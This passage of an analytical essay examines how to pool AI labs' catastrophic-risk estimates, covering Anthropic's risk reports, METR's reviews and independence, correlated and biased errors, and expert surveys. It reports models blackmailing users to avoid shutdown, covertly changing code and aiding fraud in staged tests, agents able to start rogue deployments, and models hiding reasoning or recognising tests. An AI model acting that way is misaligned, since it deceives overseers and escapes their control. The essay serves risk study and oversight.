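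Anthropic did give numbers for one danger, new kinds of biological weapons made by well-resourced groups. It estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to make one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the resulting weapon is used or escapes. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range that Mowshowitz quotes is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

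The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. If each of the three chances is independent of the others and equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, their product has a standard deviation of 0.44 in base-10 logarithms, close to the 0.5 assumed for each lab in the five-lab example. Mowshowitz thinks some of the ranges are too low, especially for large nations that expect to succeed and for accidental releases. If other labs built their estimates from the same ranges, averaging the results would not correct any such error.

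Outsiders can't easily compare the labs' claims about losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that these claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but wrote in a personal capacity. Averaging the labs' answers also only makes sense if they are answering the same question. Anthropic, for example, leaves cyberattacks out of its three main dangers.

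The labs' actions may be easier to compare than their risk ratings. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But slowing down shows only that a lab thought reducing the risk was worth the delay, not how large it thought the risk was.

### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the catastrophic harm it should expect after allowing for its safeguards. It separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it hasn't found. The undiscovered kind could be pervasive, appearing in a broad range of situations, or could appear only in particular contexts. For each of these, the risk is

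chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Anthropic supports its verdict with eight claims about these terms. The most important is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them plan or carry out harmful actions without leaving signs Anthropic could detect. In tests, models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving revealing thoughts out of what they wrote, and at disguising their actions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

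The other claims depend on it because their evidence of safety is a lack of bad signs. Anthropic hasn't seen severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models or in its tests of the current ones, so it concludes that the current models are unlikely to have it. That inference is reasonable if the tests would have revealed the problem.

Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and the tests would reveal such a tendency 90% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to 1.1%. But if the model is good at hiding the tendency, so that the tests would reveal it only 20% of the time, the same result should lower the estimate only to 8.2%.

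Suppose a second team also tests the model and finds nothing. This result adds much reassurance only if the second team's tests can catch what the first team's tests missed. If they have a 90% chance of revealing the tendency whether or not the first team missed it, the probability that the model has the tendency falls from 1.1% to 0.1%, but it stays at 1.1% if they miss exactly what the first team's tests missed.

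One lab's estimates can also share errors over time. Part of the case in August was that earlier Anthropic models had not turned out to be severely misaligned, and Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also drew on experience with earlier models. If Anthropic missed something in one generation of models, that mistake could make the next generation look safer too. A series of reassuring reports from the same lab is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated reports.

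Anthropic lists several of these weaknesses itself. It says that its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### One evaluator, four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is probably the closest thing to a joint estimate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how fast AI was improving and how they used and monitored it. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

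METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones. The agents didn't have the means to make these deployments very hard to stop, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

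The companies couldn't veto the public report, but they had to approve any private information in it. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also let any company leave silently before approving that information, so readers wouldn't know whether another company had started and dropped out.

Labs that leave without announcing it could bias a joint estimate. Suppose five labs took part, with the same random errors as in the earlier example, and the lab with the highest estimated risk always left. The average of the other four would understate the odds by a factor of about 1.3, on top of any optimism they shared. This error is modest, but readers would also lose the estimate from the lab that looked most dangerous. When any one lab could take an irreversible step, that estimate may matter more than the average.

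METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the process and some of its judgments. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

That last choice gave up an advantage of using a single evaluator. METR's finding is one organisation's judgment of four companies, not an average of four independent judgments. If METR tends to underestimate how well agents can hide, it will presumably do so at all four. This error would remain in any average of its results but mostly cancel in a comparison, so METR might be better at ranking the companies by risk than at estimating how large the risk is.

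### Where METR agreed with Anthropic

METR also published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between May and November 2026. In each, it agreed that the risk was low or very low but had doubts about part of Anthropic's assessment.

The May review concerned automated research. In February, Anthropic had reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Part of that evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

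METR agreed with the verdict because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. Pooling needs evidence like these evaluations, which came from an outsider and added information that the lab's report lacked. The absence of public reports is weaker evidence, since companies may not announce such automation.

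The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will become weaker as models improve. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it questioned the report's methods. An average of the two organisations' ratings would be "low" and would hide that doubt.

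In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

Anthropic and METR disagreed less about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than about how to describe the speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator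 implied a factor of 1.97.

METR also made a broader estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold counts only the part due to automation, so the two quantities aren't quite the same, but METR's range is wide enough that an estimate just below two means little.

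These two estimates aren't independent, because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's data. Any error in the numbers behind the 1.97 figure would carry over into it. Outsiders can't redo the analysis. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason for more people to see it.

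### How independent is METR?

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too small and lacked independence, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standard for financial auditors, who usually can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

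The following month, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six members and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can still require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

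The new terms address part of Gyges's criticism. Six people with internal access can check far more than three people reading a report, and a company that can't veto a finding has less influence over it. But the terms can't remove social ties, and METR still depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

With employee-like access, METR will base its estimates on more of the same evidence as Anthropic, so it will add less to an average of their estimates. But it will be better placed to measure Anthropic's bias, provided it has no bias of its own. Gyges's objections bear on whether METR is unbiased. METR doesn't profit from Anthropic's models, but people may still go easy on their friends, or on a company whose cooperation they need. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports are evidence that it doesn't go easy on Anthropic, though they would be stronger evidence if METR had ever rejected one of the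 three verdicts.

By December 15, 2026, Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support evaluators who work inside labs, including how to fund them and keep them independent. Public funding could remove one source of dependence, as central payment did for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

### Why different labs might make the same mistakes

Labs may use similar tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether frontier models would misbehave in staged situations. In an earlier round, models from several companies did things like blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. In the later one, models covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. Testing every company's models in the same situations makes the results easier to compare. But if the models behave better because they recognise the situations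 as tests, every company's models could look safer than they are. The more the labs rely on such tests, the more this would correlate their estimates.

Relying on models' written reasoning is another possible source of shared error. Anthropic's main claim depends partly on models being unable to keep dangerous plans out of what they write, and all four companies in METR's joint assessment gave METR their models' written reasoning. If models learned to leave their plans out, assessors at different organisations could all miss the same warning signs. Adding a lab that uses the same method wouldn't reduce this error, but adding one that could read a model's intentions from its internal activity might.

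The labs also learn from one another. Cotra writes that researchers at AI companies read rivals' papers and risk reports to see how those rivals handle problems such as alignment training. She says they learn mostly from published work because private sharing between competitors is socially and legally difficult. People also carry ideas between labs, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Neither the reading nor the movement of people shows how much the labs' errors correlate. Cotra thinks published reports usually contain too little detail to be as useful as they could be, which also limits how far one lab can copy another's mistakes.

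Cotra wants companies and evaluators to publish much more of their evidence. This would probably make the labs' conclusions more alike, which might raise the correlation between their errors. It could still improve each estimate, and it would let outsiders count each piece of evidence once instead of averaging conclusions that all draw on it. She also hopes publication would bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less than lab employees from moving fast.

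Some labs share an evaluator. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports and, according to its June 2026 progress report, also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. If several labs relied on METR's results, a flaw in its methods would affect all their estimates.

Reviewing a report can also make the reviewer and the lab agree. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, Anthropic shared drafts and answered questions, and both organisations revised their texts several times. This probably improved both documents, but each came to contain some of the other's information. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if METR had written down its own estimate before seeing Anthropic's.

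Finally, labs can use language models to check their assessments. Claude reviewed the August report for Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz, raised the same concern he had, that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests without making them safer. So a model can find fault with its own developer's argument. But if rival labs had their own models review their reports, the reviews might all miss the same flaws, because models from different companies tend to make similar errors.

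### When no single lab adds any risk

In its August report, Anthropic considered both the total risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is how much risk they add given that other companies' models exist. The two can be very different. Suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if at least one of five labs releases a certain kind of model, and further releases don't change that. If all five plan to release one, each can truthfully say that its release adds no risk, because the other four will release theirs regardless.

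Averaging these five estimates gives a marginal risk of zero. No lab has made an error, so there is no bias to correct or noise to cancel. But the labs could avoid a 5% risk by all holding back. To decide whether to do that, they would need to pool estimates of the risk from all five releases together and compare the result with the risk if none went ahead.

A lab's safety policy can depend on its rivals in a similar way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. One real argument for it is that a careful lab that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. But if every lab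 reasons this way, they may all go ahead even if their pooled estimate of the total risk is high.

### How large might the correlation be?

The labs' published verdicts aren't enough to calculate ρ, the correlation between the labs' errors. Calculating it would require numerical estimates of the same quantities from several labs, along with the true values.

Even if the labs published numbers tomorrow, their disagreement would show only the variance of their own noise, which we can call w. If the total variance of a lab's random error is σ², then

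ρ = 1 − w/σ²

Suppose the labs' estimates scatter with a standard deviation of 0.35 in base-10 log-odds. If a lab's typical random error is 0.5, the correlation between the labs' errors, ρ, is about 0.5, but if the typical error is 1, ρ is about 0.88. The same disagreement is therefore consistent with a moderate or very high correlation, depending on how large the labs' errors usually are.

Labs could learn more by predicting results that somebody can soon check. For example, each could privately write down how often a particular model will cheat on a new set of tasks, or how many ways around a safeguard an outside team will find in a month. The average error on such questions would show whether the labs share a bias, and the correlation between their remaining errors would give ρ.

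Measuring how closely the labs' errors correlate would take quite a few questions. If two labs' errors had a measured correlation of 0.5 on 25 unrelated questions, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.75. With 100 questions, the range would narrow to 0.34 to 0.63. The labs would also need to use consistent methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told EconoTimes that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. And the labs' errors might correlate more on catastrophic risk, where they have little direct evidence, than on questions about next month's tests.

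Until someone collects such data, other fields offer a rough guide. The correlation was about 0.3 to 0.5 for pollsters, 0.55 for the panel of nuclear experts, and 0.56 for strong language models that judged the same answers. Labs have private evidence about their own models, which should lower the correlation, but they also share methods and an evaluator. A guess of 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable. For the four companies that METR assessed together, that would imply:

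| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of labs | Reduction in typical miss, no bias | Reduction in typical miss, optimism of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 31% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 21% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 12% | 4% |

(The reductions compare the average of four labs with a single lab, with errors of the same size as in the five-lab example.)

If the labs are unbiased, pooling removes nearly a third of the typical miss when ρ is 0.3, but only an eighth when ρ is 0.7. If they share an optimistic bias of 0.7, pooling removes less than a tenth at either value of ρ. A regulator who can measure only ρ or the bias should therefore probably measure the bias.

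## Whether AI labs share an optimism about risk

AI labs may share an optimism about risk for three reasons. Labs gain from going ahead, people who judged the risk too high may never have joined one, and those who did join may be too ready to accept reassuring evidence. This argument is plausible, but each part is weaker than it first looks, and some critics think labs exaggerate the danger instead.

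### What labs gain by going ahead

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public. Private investors had recently valued Anthropic at about $965 billion and OpenAI at about $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Anthropic published its prospectus in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at that rate. He says the core of its business plan is using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Concluding that using AI to build better AI was too dangerous would therefore be very expensive for the company.

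Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the labs. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A lab can want to take a risk without being wrong about its size. Suppose a step would add $50 billion to the value of a lab worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would wipe the lab out. The lab's owners gain on average if the risk is below about 5%. If the step would bring the world $500 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost it $100 trillion, the world gains on average only if the risk is below about 0.5%. A lab that correctly estimated the risk at 2% would still have a reason to go ahead. Pooling would not help, because the estimates contain no error to remove.

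The example also leaves out that executives and their families would suffer in a global catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason to get the estimate right. The money biases the estimate only if it affects who makes the estimate or how they read the evidence.

### Who joins and who leaves

A group of sincere, careful people can be biased because of how its members came to be in it. Suppose the true risk of some future step is 10%. Many equally able people estimate it without bias, each with an independent random error of 0.5 in base-10 log-odds. They then decide whether to work at a lab:

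| Who joins a lab | Share of people who join | Where their estimates centre |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 10% |
| Those who put the risk below 10% | 50% | 4.2% |
| Those who put it below 5% | 26% | 2.6% |
| Those who put it above 5% | 74% | 15.5% |
| Those who put it between 5% and 20% | 50% | 10.2% |

(The centre is the average in log-odds, converted back to a percentage.)

If only people who put the risk below 10% join the labs, the labs' estimates understate the odds by a factor of 2.5, even though nobody has lied or reasoned badly. Their estimates also scatter less than the original group's (0.30 instead of 0.50), so their average looks more precise than it would if everyone had joined.

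Selection could also make the labs too pessimistic, for example if everyone who joined put the risk above 5%. Some people do join a lab because they worry about AI and want to make it safer. If labs attracted people who were worried enough to want to help but not worried enough to refuse to join, the two effects could nearly cancel, as in the last row.

People also choose jobs for reasons unrelated to their estimate of the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Someone who reasons like this could join a lab even if they think the risk is very high. Labs would then attract people with a low opinion of rival labs. This might bias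 estimates of what happens if a lab holds back, but not estimates of the danger itself.

Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). When someone like him leaves, the average worry among those who remain falls slightly. But worried people also join. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Christiano expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A few prominent cases can't show whether labs lose more worried people than they gain.

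### How honest checking can produce a bias

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion you want. It doesn't require dishonesty, and it can look like diligence.

Suppose a test classifies both dangerous and safe models correctly 80% of the time. A team accepts every reassuring result but repeats the test after an alarming one, and fails the model only if the second result is also alarming. If the two results err independently, the chance of passing a dangerous model rises from 20% to 36%. Suppose the team starts with a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous. If it treats a pass as the result of one ordinary test, it lowers its estimate to 2.7%, when the correct figure is 4%. Every lab that double-checks only alarming results would make this error in the same direction.

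The virologists Armstrong describes relied on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own, which shows how an institution can fail to catch such errors. Armstrong thinks it is natural, and even obligatory, for researchers to defend their own projects when research is so competitive. But he objects that the usual reviews developed around ordinary research problems, and nobody had reason to think they could handle a small chance of a virus escaping and causing a disaster. An AI lab's internal safety review might have the same weakness if everyone involved wants the model released.

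The evidence that AI labs share an optimism about risk is thin. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of researchers in the AI industry said companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI agreed with the public. We would expect industry researchers to lean this way because they have a stake in the answer, but the gap is small, and the question was about what companies should be allowed to do, not about a fact.

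Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned about AI risk, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Senior staff presumably own more shares, so if motivated reasoning were the main influence on their views, they should be less concerned. Marks's account is some evidence against that explanation, but it is only one person's impression.

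### Dangers that nobody listed

A more specific argument that the labs share an optimism about risk comes from their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but they speak only for themselves.

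They found that none of the five labs stated how much remaining risk it would accept, or described a process for estimating how likely the dangers were. The labs mostly listed the paths to disaster they could foresee and planned for those. They also didn't allow enough for the chance that tests would miss a dangerous ability. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand them well enough. In the same document, it promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat.

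Leaving dangers off a list lowers the estimated total risk. Suppose a lab lists five paths to disaster, each with a remaining risk of 0.2%, and reports a total of 1%. If there is also a 10% chance that it has missed a path, and a missed path would lead to disaster 20% of the time, the total is about 3%. Labs that work from similar lists would all understate the risk by about the same amount. A lab could also overestimate the dangers it does list, but the two errors would cancel only if they were about the same size.

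This argument for a shared optimism does not depend on labs' motives, but Collman and colleagues do suspect a motive. They expect that an honest assessment of risk would discourage investment and lead policymakers to question whether labs should be allowed to exist, so labs are under pressure to avoid making one.

A missing number might also mean that a lab didn't know what to write. We can't use the argument to estimate the size of the bias, because the frameworks contain no estimates to compare. The argument also concerns documents from December 2023 to March 2025. Anthropic has since published numerical ranges for biological weapons and assessed misalignment that its tests may have missed, which answers part of the criticism. Selection may affect the critics too. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with today's understanding, and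 someone who thought the danger slight would be unlikely to write for such a series.

### The charge that labs exaggerate

Other critics think labs exaggerate the danger. According to VandeHei and Allen, they accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals.

In September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approval. He said of the fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure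 their tech is safe*.

A lab might want a slowdown for commercial reasons, whether or not Sacks is right about the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that racing for profit makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company in the lead could benefit from rules that kept every company in its current position.

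Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test of sincerity, since a lab that feared its next step could choose not to take it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gives a partial answer. In it, 1,171 lab employees asked the US government to support tools for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A lab can therefore sincerely want everyone to stop while refusing to stop by itself, but it would behave the same way if it only wanted to hold back its rivals.

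Costly actions are better evidence of a lab's views on risk than its statements. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is nearly $8 billion, though Anthropic would lose only part of that because it continues to sell its existing models. The delay might also be good publicity, though expensive, for a company about to sell shares.

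The delay makes it less likely that Anthropic's warnings are pure marketing. But a delay doesn't show how large a lab thinks the risk is, so Anthropic's estimate could still be too low.

Anthropic's prospectus gives mixed evidence about whether the company is optimistic about risk. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus spends 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and warns of risks to humanity's existence. Yet Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down quite a lot, and Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors. Companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

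### What a lab says and what it acts on

A lab could exaggerate the risk in public and still be too optimistic when it makes decisions. Suppose the true risk is 10%, a lab privately believes it is 3%, and its chief executive tells reporters 10% to get their attention. The public figure is correct by accident, but the lab acts on the 3%. Pooling the public estimates of several such labs would reveal no optimism, even though each lab was taking too much risk.

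Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. If he is right, the labs' public statements understate how much risk their leaders see.

Public statements also tend to be about a different risk from the one labs would need to estimate when deciding whether to take a particular step. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10% to 25%, while Anthropic rated the risk from its July 2026 models "low". These estimates are compatible because Amodei's covers everything AI might eventually do, while Anthropic's covers particular models that already exist. Labs deciding on a particular step would need to pool estimates like Anthropic's.

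A lab's incentive to overstate or understate risk also depends on how the estimate will be used. A lab that hopes its warnings will lead to rules for everyone has a reason to report a high risk. If the pooled figure decided whether the lab could release its next model, the lab would have a reason to report a low one. So even proof that a lab exaggerates risk in public would not show whether it would overstate or understate risk in a binding pool.

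### How insiders compare with outsiders

Several people at labs have given their own risk estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply to Coxon that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates by Amodei and Elon Musk. These people chose to speak, so they aren't a representative sample of lab staff.

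The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most useful recent figures for comparison. It gives answers from May and June 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Because the panel includes people from industry and the institute doesn't report their answers on catastrophe separately, the figures allow a comparison with experts in general, not with outsiders alone. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of people who work in national security.

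*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 answered the version of the extinction question shown below. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard.

| Who | What they estimated | Answer |
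|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome from AI | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Doom" from AI | About 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 2% |
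| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| National-security practitioners | AI catastrophe kills at least 10 million people by 2050 | 40% of them said 5% or more |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60% |

People at labs who give numbers seem more worried than most other experts. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of shared optimism, that labs are full of people who think AI is safe. But the questions differ in what counts as a disaster and by when it would have to happen. The numbers may also be less exact than they look. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is making a wild guess.

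Risk estimates can depend heavily on who answers. The Harvard audience's median was about ten times the researchers', probably in large part because people who attend an event on AI's existential risk already worry about it. Lab employees who post their estimates online could also be people who already worry about it.

Insiders may be more worried mainly because they expect faster progress. The panel's median risk is five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Suppose two people accept both of the panel's figures and consider only those two scenarios. If one gives rapid progress a 30% chance and the other gives it 60%, they arrive at risks of 4.4% and 6.8%, even though they agree about how dangerous AI would be at either speed. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between panel members from industry, universities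 and policy in their forecasts of AI progress, so working in industry doesn't by itself seem to change these expectations much.

People who expect AI to do a lot of good can still take its dangers seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The experts also gave a higher chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, at 62% compared with the public's 35%.

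Some surveys measure concern without asking for a probability. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worries them most about AI, and concludes that for most of them it isn't the existential threat. A researcher could put that risk at 5% and still name something more immediate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show how large they think the risk is, because people who agree about the risk may disagree about what to do.

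*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the same question as the researchers. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence that their estimate is accurate, because they learned from much of the same text, including people's published estimates. Their developers also have a stake in the answer, so the models may not be neutral.

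### Why a gap can't show who is biased

Suppose insiders and outsiders answered exactly the same question, in samples large enough for random errors to cancel. Insiders' estimates centre on 15% and outsiders' on 5%, so the insiders' odds are 3.4 times as high. That gap is the same whatever the true risk is:

| True risk | Insiders' error | Outsiders' error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 times too high | 5.2 times too high |
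| 5% | 3.4 times too high | None |
| 15% | None | 3.4 times too low |
| 30% | 2.4 times too low | 8.1 times too low |

(The errors are in the odds.)

Someone who trusts outsiders would conclude that the labs exaggerate, while someone who thinks insiders know more, because they see models before release, would conclude that outsiders are complacent. Even though the labs are more worried than everyone else, they are still too optimistic if the true risk is 30%.

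Outsiders' forecasting records give some reason not to treat their estimates as the standard. Experts in an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted in 2022 that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025. This spring, the median expert on the institute's current panel predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

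If outsiders underestimate the speed of progress, they probably also underestimate the risk, because they think faster progress is more dangerous. But insiders could be right about the speed and wrong about how dangerous it is. The forecasts that could be checked so far have mostly been about what AI can do, and a good record on those is weak evidence that someone can estimate the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened.

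### What each possibility would mean for pooling

If nobody knows whether labs lean towards optimism or pessimism, there is no reason to shift the pooled estimate up or down in log-odds, but its users should be much less sure of it. As with the polls' shared error, this extra uncertainty also raises the average risk when the estimate is small. If the labs are equally likely to have made the odds five times too low or five times too high, a pooled estimate of 1% becomes an average risk of 2.5%, which would reverse a decision based on an agreed limit of 2%.

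Pooling helps more if the bias differs from lab to lab. Suppose three labs make the odds five times too low and two make them five times too high. If we ignore random errors, averaging the log-odds leaves the odds only 1.4 times too low. The median is still five times too low, because it is the estimate of one of the three optimistic labs, and those three would also win a vote. So with mixed biases the average can be much better than the rules that protect against extreme estimates. How much better depends on how the biases happen to split. If four of the five labs were optimistic, the average would leave the odds 2.6 times too low.

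When a lab estimates the risk of its own next step, optimism throughout is probably the most likely of these possibilities. That is the step the lab has the strongest interest in taking, and any dangers it forgets can only lower its risk estimate. The evidence is indirect, though, and the worried staff and the delayed training run suggest the optimism may be moderate.

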